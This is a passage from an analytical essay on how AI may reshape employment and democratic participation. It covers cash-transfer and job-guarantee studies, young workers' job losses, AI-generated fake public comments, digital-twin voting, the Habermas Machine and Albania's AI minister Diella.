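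The researchers randomly divided 745 men and women aged 18 to 45 into three groups. One group did paid surveying work for about two months, the second received weekly cash of equal value, and the third served as a control. Work raised psychological and social well-being substantially more than cash did. When the researchers offered to let workers continue for a while without pay, 66 per cent were willing, although they were very poor. In an earlier draft, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone did not improve well-being and that the benefits of work were concentrated among men.

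This is strong evidence that a job can be worth more than its wage. Joblessness is normal in the camp, so the refugees were not simply ashamed of being idle among busy neighbours. But they had very few alternatives to work, whereas someone in Chicago with an income and no job could take a course, coach a football team or move to another city. Any organised activity might have had a similar effect, and two months is too short to show whether surveying becomes as dull as other jobs. The result for men resembles the one in Marienthal, where women still had unpaid work that others plainly needed them to do. That suggests the men lacked a necessary task more than a wage.

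### Money with no work attached

Larger trials in rich countries have tested how people respond to unconditional cash. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. Recipients' household incomes averaged $29,000 a year, according to the University of Toronto Department of Economics' *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*, so the payments were equal to about two-fifths of that income. OpenAI, whose products may replace workers, provided $24 million of the almost $40 million handed out, through the research organisation OpenResearch. It therefore funded much of the best evidence on replacing workers' wages, but the study's design was sound, and Pathways to Work, a US government clearinghouse, gives it a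 high rating.

Recipients worked roughly one to two hours a week less than the control group. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small improvements in job quality. Recipients were happier than the control group, but only in the first year. OpenResearch emphasises that cash gave people the flexibility to deal with their own needs, which an average may not capture. A recipient who cut back a second job to look after a sick parent would appear in the employment figures as a small loss.

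Lottery winners get larger sums and don't lose them after three years. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), by David Cesarini and colleagues, found that Swedish winners reduced their annual earnings by about 1.1 per cent of the prize. Someone who won $100,000 would earn about $1,100 a year less, so most people who won that much carried on working. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading. It came largely from greater satisfaction with their finances, and the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller.

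Retirement offers a cleaner test of status. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, used a long-running German survey to follow people as they retired. Those who retired from a job were about as satisfied with life afterwards as before. Those who had been unemployed became markedly more satisfied, although they had no job before or after. Little in their lives had changed except that they were now pensioners, whom nobody expected to work.

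The American recipients and Swedish winners could work if they liked, and most people around them did. The studies show that an income does not make most people give up work, which matters to a government worried that a cash scheme would lead many workers to quit. They show much less about people who have an income but can't find work, or about a whole society that has lost its jobs. Participants also weren't taxed to fund the trials, and paying 1,000 people scattered over two states will not push up rents as paying everyone might.

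The German result is the most hopeful for a society with few jobs, because it suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a norm, and norms can change. Andrew Clark (2003) found something similar in Britain, where unemployed people, particularly men, were less unhappy if more people around them were also unemployed. Marienthal is a reason not to rely too heavily on this. Retired people also have a pension and decades of work to look back on, which a 22-year-old who has never had a job lacks.

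### Fewer jobs for beginners

A jobless society is still a thought experiment. The most detailed American evidence on AI and employment comes from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's monthly records to compare employment in occupations such as software development and customer service, where AI can do many of the tasks, with employment in other occupations.

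Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers the period up to June 2026 and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about 11 per cent since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations has grown by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group (89 jobs against 110 for every 100 at the start). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

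Employers have reduced young people's employment mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than by dismissing them, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people tend to use it as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before many people used generative AI. The gaps are also larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring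 of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. These findings give the pattern some support, but the early start makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in unemployment. They used the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, the first summer in which they thought AI use at work might be common enough to matter. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

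Both findings could be right. Suppose a graduate who wanted to be a programmer takes a job in a garden centre. She counts as employed in the household survey, while the payroll data show one fewer young programmer. She has an income, though perhaps a smaller one, but misses the training a programming job would have given her. The studies may therefore differ partly because young people can miss out on that training while still earning an income. The household survey also covers far fewer young workers than the payroll data, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

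Graduates often blame AI. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, a 21-year-old engineer from Georgia Tech who made about 450 applications and got about 19 interviews but no offers. Her experience doesn't show that the jobs have disappeared, because AI has also made it much easier for everyone to apply, as on Freelancer.com, and a graduate may now need several times as many applications to get the same job.

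The training matters even if every graduate finds something to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment has fallen among young people in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. AI seems good at codified knowledge, but people acquire tacit knowledge largely by working for several years in junior jobs that use codified knowledge. A firm that stops hiring beginners therefore still gets its output this year, but has fewer experienced people to choose from in ten years.

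An individual firm may not find it worthwhile to prevent this. Suppose a trainee costs $30,000 more than using AI, and will later be worth an extra $50,000 to whoever employs them. Training them is good for the economy. But if there is an even chance that they will leave for a competitor, the firm can expect only $25,000 of the benefit, so it will use AI instead. A trainee could close the gap by accepting lower pay, but only if someone else can help cover their living costs.

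### Labour's share of income

The *labour share* is the part of output that goes to workers in pay and benefits. In American businesses outside farming, it was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose by 2.2 per cent, while hourly pay and benefits fell by 0.1 per cent after inflation.

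Commentators disagree about how much AI has contributed to the decline in workers' share of national income. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, attributes the decline at least partly to companies adopting AI. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), says that the recent productivity gains predate AI. GDN Online lists older causes, including weaker unions and the movement of well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) notes that workers' bargaining position improved briefly during the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, and has deteriorated since.

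Most of the fall in labour's share of income happened too early for AI to have caused it. In the chart Phillips presents, the share peaks at 66.2 per cent in 1960 and mostly stays between about 54 and 57 per cent after 2010. AI could account for some of the last percentage point or two, but that would not prove that it had replaced anyone. A boom in chip and data-centre sales raises profits, and so lowers labour's share, even if every worker keeps the same job and wage.

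Forecasts are more dramatic. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, worried that 2026 graduates could face the highest unemployment in years, but Fairlie and Wu's figures for that summer do not support this.

In February, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, set out several scenarios for how AI might affect jobs, without choosing one, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026). In one, the economy grows quickly while many people become "essentially unemployable", as HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) reports. In November he still saw "relatively little displacement" and some evidence that AI was adding jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He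 thought much would depend on whether AI companies kept competing. If they do, AI may become a cheap commodity and its benefits will spread widely, largely through lower prices. If a few companies win, more of the money will go to their owners.

The small effects so far are only weak evidence against the larger forecasts, because employers take years to reorganise around a new technology and figures up to June 2026 reflect the tools they had adopted by then. But AI's continued improvement does not confirm those forecasts. Even if a model can do a task, firms may not reorganise to use it, regulators may not allow it, or customers may not accept it.

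### Four ways to replace a wage

If the larger forecasts come true, governments will have to decide which of a job's purposes to replace. The main proposals replace different ones.

A universal income is a regular payment to everyone, with no requirement to work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost around $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the country's GDP. Labour's lost share of income happens to be about the same size. It has fallen 13.4 percentage points from its peak in a sector that produces 76 per cent of GDP, a loss equal to about 10 per cent of GDP (13.4 per cent of 76 per cent). That money now goes to others, who would have to give it up to fund the payments.

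Such a payment distributes income regardless of who deserves it, so officials wouldn't have to decide who is an artist, as they do in Ireland. Kasy and Lehner, two economists who have studied the rival schemes, point out that an unconditional income also strengthens people's bargaining position with employers and bureaucracies. In the earlier example, it might raise the least the worker will accept from $100 a day to $130. But it can't raise the $150 ceiling set by the machine's cost, and if the machine costs $120, the payment removes a job that the worker would otherwise have taken. The payment also doesn't give people a sense of purpose.

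Under broad ownership of capital, people would receive income from shares they held directly or through a public fund. Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend had no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Because nearly every resident gets the dividend, researchers can study its effects on the wider economy, which they can't do in a trial with scattered recipients. However, the dividend is far too small to live on.

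Each adult would need $300,000 of assets to receive $12,000 a year at a return of 4 per cent. For 265 million adults, that comes to nearly $80 trillion, roughly the value of the American stock market. A fund would therefore have to start small and grow. The value of ownership also depends on who gets the gains from AI. In a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) asked whether AI would raise living standards broadly or widen inequality. If a few companies earn most of the profits, owning shares in them replaces lost wages fairly well. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, people gain as customers and the shares may not be worth much.

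A public job guarantee offers work to anyone who can't find it. Austria has tested one in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. According to Kasy and Lehner, anyone there who had been out of work for more than nine months could take part from October 2020, and nobody lost benefits for refusing. After up to eight weeks of training, participants took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers or joined a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry. Some designed their own projects.

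*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates the scheme through three comparisons. The first is between participants who started earlier and those who started later, with the order chosen at random within pairs of similar people. The second is between the town and a weighted combination of similar towns, and the third is between participants and unemployed people elsewhere. Participants were better off financially and in other ways, though their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply, with no sign that other people had lost their jobs because of the scheme.

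People still waiting for their jobs already reported better well-being, status and social inclusion than similar people in other towns, according to Kasy and Lehner. A job that hasn't started can't structure anyone's day, so part of the benefit came from the assurance that they had a place in the town. A universal income might give some of the same assurance, although the refugees who received cash apparently benefited little from it.

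The Austrian scheme served a small group in a country where most people work, and the town had useful jobs for them. A guarantee for half of all adults would need tens of millions of such jobs. If AI could do most of them better, participants would eventually notice, and it is hard to feel useful doing work that your employer would rather give to a machine. People might find it easier to feel useful looking after children or visiting the old than doing carpentry, because a child or a lonely person often wants the company as much as the service.

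Moving taxes from labour to capital or computing protects government revenue and helps workers only indirectly. It can also correct the present system's bias towards automation. Suppose an employee costs $100 a day, of which $15 is payroll tax, and AI can do the same work for $90. The employer chooses AI, although the employee would cost only $85 without the tax. Cutting the payroll tax removes the bias, but the government then has to raise the money elsewhere. A tax on computing would raise revenue from the machines that displace workers, but it would also fall on a hospital using AI to read scans, and companies could avoid it by renting computers in another country. A tax on profits would not fall on the hospital's use of AI, but companies could still move some of their profits abroad.

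These proposals are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. A tax on capital could pay for a universal income, and a job guarantee could serve people who want more than the money. But none of them restores people's ability to withhold work that somebody needs. An income funded from profits would last only as long as the government was willing to pay it, and a government that no longer needs workers may have less reason to continue.

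### Whether people would miss it

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, so we should welcome its disappearance if we can share the proceeds. He objects to employers' control over people's time, the insecurity of many jobs, and the tendency of work to take over the rest of life. On this view, the refugees and the villagers of Marienthal show how badly poor people fare when they have nothing to do, which is a reason to give them money, education and freedom of movement rather than jobs. Retired people, students and homemakers already have standing without a wage. Even Jahoda's theory supports this view, because it treats the latent functions as by-products of employment, and other activities, such as singing in a choir, can also provide company and a regular commitment.

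Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog made the opposing case in *The Goods of Work (Other Than Money!)* (2016). They argue that work lets people become excellent at something, contribute to society, belong to a community and win recognition. People can get these goods elsewhere, but most adults spend much of their time at work, so those shut out of good jobs lose a great deal. If everyone had their days free, the point about time would no longer hold, but the point about contribution would. A choir can usually manage without one of its tenors, whereas someone who repairs boilers knows that a family would be cold if they stayed at home. Being paid also shows them that a stranger wanted the repair enough to pay for it.

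The refugees' willingness to work without pay partly supports both sides. It shows that the activity mattered apart from the income, as Gheaus and Herzog would expect, and that it need not be paid employment, as Danaher would point out. Structure and company look replaceable if somebody organises and funds the replacements before people need them. The empty library in Marienthal suggests that people won't reliably do this for themselves. Being needed is harder to arrange. A government can pay someone to repair boilers after machines can do it, but the family would no longer depend on that person for heat.

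## Political representation: information, consent and accountability

A single vote almost never decides an election, and pollsters can often predict the result before anyone has voted, but democracies still ask everyone to vote. Philosophers have given several justifications for this, and an AI that knew exactly what each citizen wanted would satisfy some of them but not others.

### What voting is for

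The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* distinguishes defending democracy instrumentally, for its results compared with those of other systems, from defending it intrinsically, for something in the method itself. If a dictator happened to pass exactly the laws that a democracy would have passed, someone who cared only about good laws would have no complaint, but someone who valued democracy intrinsically would still object.

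One instrumental argument for political representation is that rulers look after people who have some power over them. African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because politicians who face elections have a reason to respond to hungry people.

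Another justification is that a crowd can know more than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, considered a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the right answer, the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters and about 98 per cent with 10,001. This assumes that people vote for what they believe is right and make their mistakes independently. Critics doubt that real voters' mistakes are ever independent, since voters share newspapers, friends and prejudices. John Dewey claimed, more modestly, that experts may know how to solve a problem but need ordinary people to tell them where the problems are.

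Mill and Rousseau thought that democracy also improves the people who take part, because they have to listen to others and justify themselves. Elections let people remove their rulers without violence, which the philosopher Karl Popper considered more important than choosing good ones. This works only if the losers leave office, and rulers have usually had some reason to do so because they depended on their citizens' taxes and labour.

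The intrinsic arguments are mostly about fairness and consent. Discussion will not end disagreements about abortion or taxes, and an older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether settling them democratically is inherently fair. Giving each person one vote treats everyone's judgement as equally important. The argument from consent is more difficult, because people who voted against a government did not obviously consent to it. They did have a say in who would govern, though, and nobody else could have had it for them. Asking is constitutive of consent, so even a surgeon who could perfectly predict that a patient would agree to an operation would still have to ask.

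### Twenty-two million comments

Between elections, Americans can also take part in government by commenting on proposed regulations. Federal agencies must publish most of the rules they propose, invite comments and consider the relevant ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing the net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster speeds. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

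Both sides of the net neutrality debate submitted fake comments. A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted millions supporting repeal, and a college student used a script to submit about seven million opposing repeal, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Only about 6 per cent of comments were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022).

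Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the episode as an example of second-order decoupling. If comments matter for the information and arguments in them, a million copies of a good argument are worth about as much as one, and the extra comments were mainly a burden on the staff. But if a comment matters as evidence that a citizen cared enough to write, a script that writes in citizens' names destroys its value as evidence.

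Legal scholars have argued for years about the value of mass comments. In *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Michael Herz of Cardozo Law School says that an agency is not holding a referendum, and that 50,000 identical submissions are usually no more useful to it than a single copy. He worries more about what the senders might have written instead. In 2021 the Education Department asked borrowers what had gone wrong with a loan-forgiveness programme that had rejected 98 per cent of applications. It received 48,332 comments. By Herz's count, about 35,500 of them repeated all or part of two stock messages, which complained about red tape and contained little the department didn't already know.

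Nina Mendelson, another law professor, replies in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* that the law lets people submit "data, views, or arguments", so an agency can't ignore views. Many rules depend on values as well as facts, such as how much a nearby accessible bathroom matters to the dignity of someone in a wheelchair. She doesn't want a referendum either, and thinks agencies must filter out fake comments. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, says members of the public tend to see commenting as a vote.

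Even on Herz's view, fake comments can do more than waste time. He points out that if 15,000 borrowers report that the same instruction misled them, the department learns that the problem is widespread. Such reports are worthless if nobody had the experience, whereas an argument is equally good whoever makes it. The fakes of 2017 were mostly copies, which made them easy to spot. A language model could invent 15,000 different borrowers, each with a plausible story about the instruction. AI therefore also threatens the value of comments as information, which the 2017 scripts left mostly intact.

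*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concluded that such comments were not a crisis "at this time", but it appeared several months before ChatGPT. A writer in ProMarket (2021) had criticised an earlier report behind that article, accusing the experts of trivialising fraud by renaming fraudulent comments "malattributed". The complaint is partly about the purpose of public comments, because someone whose name appears on a comment they never wrote has a grievance even if the agency learned nothing false from it.

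### Letters without constituents

Politicians have traditionally taken letters as evidence of what matters to voters, because writing one takes effort. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could exploit this. Students wrote letters on six subjects, including gun control and taxes, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote similar ones. The researchers emailed 32,398 letters to about 7,200 state legislators and counted the replies.

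Legislators replied to emails written by GPT-3 only about 2 percentage points less often than to emails written by people. There was no real difference on three of the six subjects, and the gap was about 4 points on the other three. GPT-3 made some mistakes. One of its emails introduced "Rebecca Johnson" as a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious. Newer models would rarely make that mistake.

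A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, since a busy office may answer everything that looks coherent. The students' letters weren't from real constituents either, so the experiment shows that legislators' offices treated two kinds of invented letter almost alike. It didn't test whether they could recognize a genuine one. It seems unlikely that they could, but a letter about a particular road or school might still show that its author was local.

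In the best-known recent case, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, rejected rules in June 2025 that would have put fees on new gas heaters to encourage electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent almost 2,500 premature deaths. The board voted 7–5, so switching two votes would have passed the rules. It had received more than 20,000 emails against them, while most agenda items attract fewer than ten. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, the emails came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board.

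The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* (Takemura) reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies the company used AI in this campaign. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies, three of them from people who knew nothing about the letters. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of letters sent without the supposed sender's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The board also had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the 250 or so people who joined the meeting worried about the cost.

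In the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters against similar rules on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that staff at the local air district recommended a one-year delay after receiving the comments. Here too, it is hard to say how much the letters mattered.

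Suppose, though, that all 20,000 people in Los Angeles had agreed to send their emails. CiviClick says it approached more than half a million people, so a response of about 4 per cent is believable. Each person may have spent a few seconds on it. The board would then have learned that 20,000 people preferred cheap heaters when asked, but it would still have been a mistake to interpret their emails the way it had interpreted the handful of letters it usually received.

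### What California decided to protect

Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort", and asked how a politician could know what really matters to people once AI reduces that effort to zero (*Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*).

His bill became law on 30 September 2026. It had passed its final votes 74–0 and 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), AI systems do not count as members of the public under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. The law also bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part, but it lets people use AI for their own comments, provided they send no more than an ordinary person might.

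The law therefore doesn't restore the friction that Cabaldon said was missing. A resident can still have a chatbot write an eloquent letter in ten seconds, and a company can help 20,000 residents do so. California instead requires that somebody chose to take part. The legislators wrote that their laws on public participation presuppose "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment" and membership of the political community. This wording is strange because the same statute still counts corporations as persons.

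A good reason not to require effort in public comments is that a long letter has always been evidence of spare time and education as well as of concern. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) points out that AI helps people draft comments and testimony, especially people with disabilities. It also describes Objector, a British service that writes objections to building projects in minutes. The couple who created it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours, more than most people have, fighting plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque.

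Replacing effort with another barrier creates similar problems. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals from people refused official information, stopped accepting them by email in 2026 because so many contained long, inaccurate AI text. Appellants now have to use a web form or post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that staff worried about excluding people who are not "tech savvy". The office also charges €50 per appeal, which deters mass filing but is much harder for some people to afford than for others.

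Agencies have meanwhile begun to use AI to read public comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran, 2023) described AI as a powerful way to cope with mass comments but warned that it might undermine the purposes of commenting, which include accuracy and accountability. If AI writes the comments and AI then counts those for and against, the result is an opinion poll with self-selected respondents. An agency would do better to commission a poll of a representative sample, and to hold public meetings if it wants to know who cares enough to attend.

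### Predicting voters instead of asking them

Polls take time, and most people don't answer them. Some researchers therefore propose using a *digital twin*, an AI model of a particular person's political views, to estimate what citizens think. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a thesis, found that specially trained models could correctly predict which of two policies a person would prefer in 70 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

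*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports that models predicted individual votes with around 85 per cent accuracy across three elections, but the predicted vote shares of some groups were wrong by 10 percentage points or more.

The two figures are compatible because mistakes can all go the same way. If 55 of 100 tenants vote for the left and 45 for the right, a model that gets 85 of them right makes 15 mistakes. If it makes about as many in each direction, the total hardly changes. If it mistakes 15 right-wing tenants for left-wing ones, it gives the left 70 votes instead of 55. It may make the opposite mistake about homeowners, and then the overall result will look excellent even though both groups are badly misrepresented. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, models do worst on small groups because developers train them to do well on average, which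 means accepting worse performance in rare situations to improve it in common ones.

If the twins were perfect, laws could reflect what everybody wanted on thousands of questions that never reach a ballot. This would satisfy one of the instrumental arguments for democracy better than ever. But citizens would get no practice in politics, and according to the thesis, people who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting for. They also would not have consented to anything, just as the surgeon's patient had not.

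If AI predictions replaced votes, the hardest part would be removing a government. Party observers can watch people count paper ballots, but only an election could show a defeated president that millions of predictions were right. Somebody would also have to keep a record of how each citizen was expected to vote, and the secret ballot exists more or less to prevent such records.

A twin could act as a delegate or as a trustee, two roles that *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts. A delegate votes as its owner would have voted, while a trustee votes for its owner's interests even when the owner disagrees. A perfect trustee might produce better laws, but it would also be a form of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. The usual objection to epistocracy is that any test of expertise is likely to favour people of a similar background with similar biases. Condorcet's arithmetic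 provides another objection. If 1,001 citizens all use the same trustee, and it is right about an issue 60 per cent of the time, their majority is also right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority would be right more often if each citizen judged independently, even with only a 51 per cent chance of being right.

AI representation looks more attractive where people care almost only about results. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes AI models that would vote on shareholders' behalf at company meetings. Many small shareholders never vote, and many others already leave it to a fund manager. If an AI voted their shares as they would have liked, few would feel they had lost their voice, and those who did could sell their shares.

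### The people who stay at home

Supporters of AI representation can reasonably reply to most of this that real democracies fall far short of the ideal. In many countries young and poor people vote less than old and rich ones, and hardly anyone except the affected companies follows the details of regulation. Mendelson says regulated firms and well-funded industry groups dominated public comment for too long. A reasonably accurate model of absent citizens might treat them more equally than a procedure in which they don't appear at all.

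If a model fills in the votes of people who don't turn out, whether the result matches what the majority wants depends on how accurately the model predicts those votes. Suppose half a city's adults are young and half are old. A new bus service has the support of 60 per cent of the young and 42 per cent of the old, and so of 51 per cent of all adults. In a referendum, 35 per cent of the young and 70 per cent of the old turn out. If voters in each group think like non-voters, only 48 per cent of the votes are for the bus service, and the proposal fails. If a model predicts the missing votes perfectly and they are added, the proposal passes. But if the model understates support among young non-voters by 10 points, the total is still about 48 per cent. That error has to be below about 3 points for the proposal to pass, and *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* reports some errors of 10 points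 or more.

Models will probably improve, so this objection isn't permanent. A more lasting one is that some people don't vote because they dislike every option, and a model that votes for them overrides that choice. Whoever adjusts the model would also control a large block of votes, belonging to the citizens least likely to notice. There are other ways to raise turnout, such as compulsory voting. Australia has it, and about nine in ten registered voters there take part. This serves nearly all the purposes of an election, because citizens still cast their own votes.

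The reply is stronger for the thousands of small decisions that will never go to a referendum. An air board that has heard from gas companies and environmentalists, but not from tenants with asthma, could learn something from a model's estimate of what those tenants think, and could then ask some of them. Used this way, the model would serve Dewey's purpose of finding out where the problems are, and nobody would have to claim that the tenants had taken part.

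### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people who do take part. In the 2024 paper *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate laws are those that citizens could accept after free and reasoned discussion.

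Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose one by simulated election. The members then criticised that statement and the system revised it. In total, 5,734 people took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the views within groups often moved closer together. The revised statements took account of dissenters while respecting the majority's position.

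The human mediators were ordinary participants, and professionals might have done better. The participants also never had to talk to one another, which is a serious omission for a system named after Habermas. A perfect version of the system would find wording that everybody could accept, if any existed. Since the members state their own views and judge the result, it leaves much more room for consent than a digital twin does. It does less for the purpose that Mill and Rousseau cared about, because nobody has to answer an opponent in person. It may also produce what Sunstein would call an incompletely theorized agreement, whose supporters will later discover that they meant different things by it.

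Later projects used AI at a larger scale but gave it a smaller role. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county proposed ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on one another's suggestions. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results for local leaders, who were free to ignore them. A bad summary could mislead the leaders, though anyone could check it against the record of the residents' own ideas and votes.

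### Machines in office

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. This resembles Obama's use of an autopen, because the machine only produced the text. The councillors made the decision, so a citizen who disliked the ordinance knew whom to blame.

Albania went further in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. Diella had begun as an assistant on the government's website and appeared on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Rama promised that it would make public tenders completely free of corruption. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister,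 so a person was still legally in charge.

If Diella worked perfectly, Albania would get honest contracts, which would be a considerable achievement, but it is less clear that anyone could be held to account for them. The threat of removal has no effect on a program. Voters can threaten to remove Rama instead, but that makes sense only if he can control what the program does, and if he can, perhaps someone who wants to rig a tender can too. If no official could influence the program, none could corrupt it, but none could correct its mistakes either. In December 2025 prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations did not concern Diella's own decisions, but they show why it matters who maintains it.

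Publishing every bid, the scoring rules and the reasons for each award would help, because a losing company could then challenge a mistake. This would help just as much if a human minister awarded the contracts. AI might still be useful for comparing bids and flagging odd ones, with a named official who has to sign the contract and explain it.

### Whether people would accept it

In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 per cent of European respondents favoured giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. How seriously to take this is hard to know, because the question was hypothetical and respondents may have been judging their politicians rather than algorithms.

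Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) ran a more careful test in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*. They randomly assigned 572 Germans to read about one of three ways of deciding the EU budget: by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by politicians with AI's advice. Respondents thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most opportunity to participate. For the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, they rated politicians with AI's advice about as highly as politicians alone, and rated AI alone lower. Respondents therefore drew roughly the same distinction as philosophers, since they were willing to let AI improve the results but did not think it could replace their own part in the decision.

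Experiments on correspondence suggest the same, though they test a much smaller step. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes work by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, who showed people different replies from a legislator, including a standard form letter and replies that AI wrote with varying amounts of human oversight. They found that AI could increase constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. A voter who has only received form letters might reasonably prefer a good AI reply, though that preference may not last if they start to wonder whether the legislator has read their letter.

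Neither experiment put anyone on the losing side of a decision that mattered to them. A government most needs people to accept its procedures when they have lost, and someone whose taxes had just doubled might view AI differently from a survey respondent.

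## The state's dependence on its people: taxes, soldiers and labour

Citizens have some power over their government even between elections, because it needs them to pay its taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Constitutions don't generally list this dependence as a safeguard, so if AI takes over the work, the safeguard may weaken without any change in the law.

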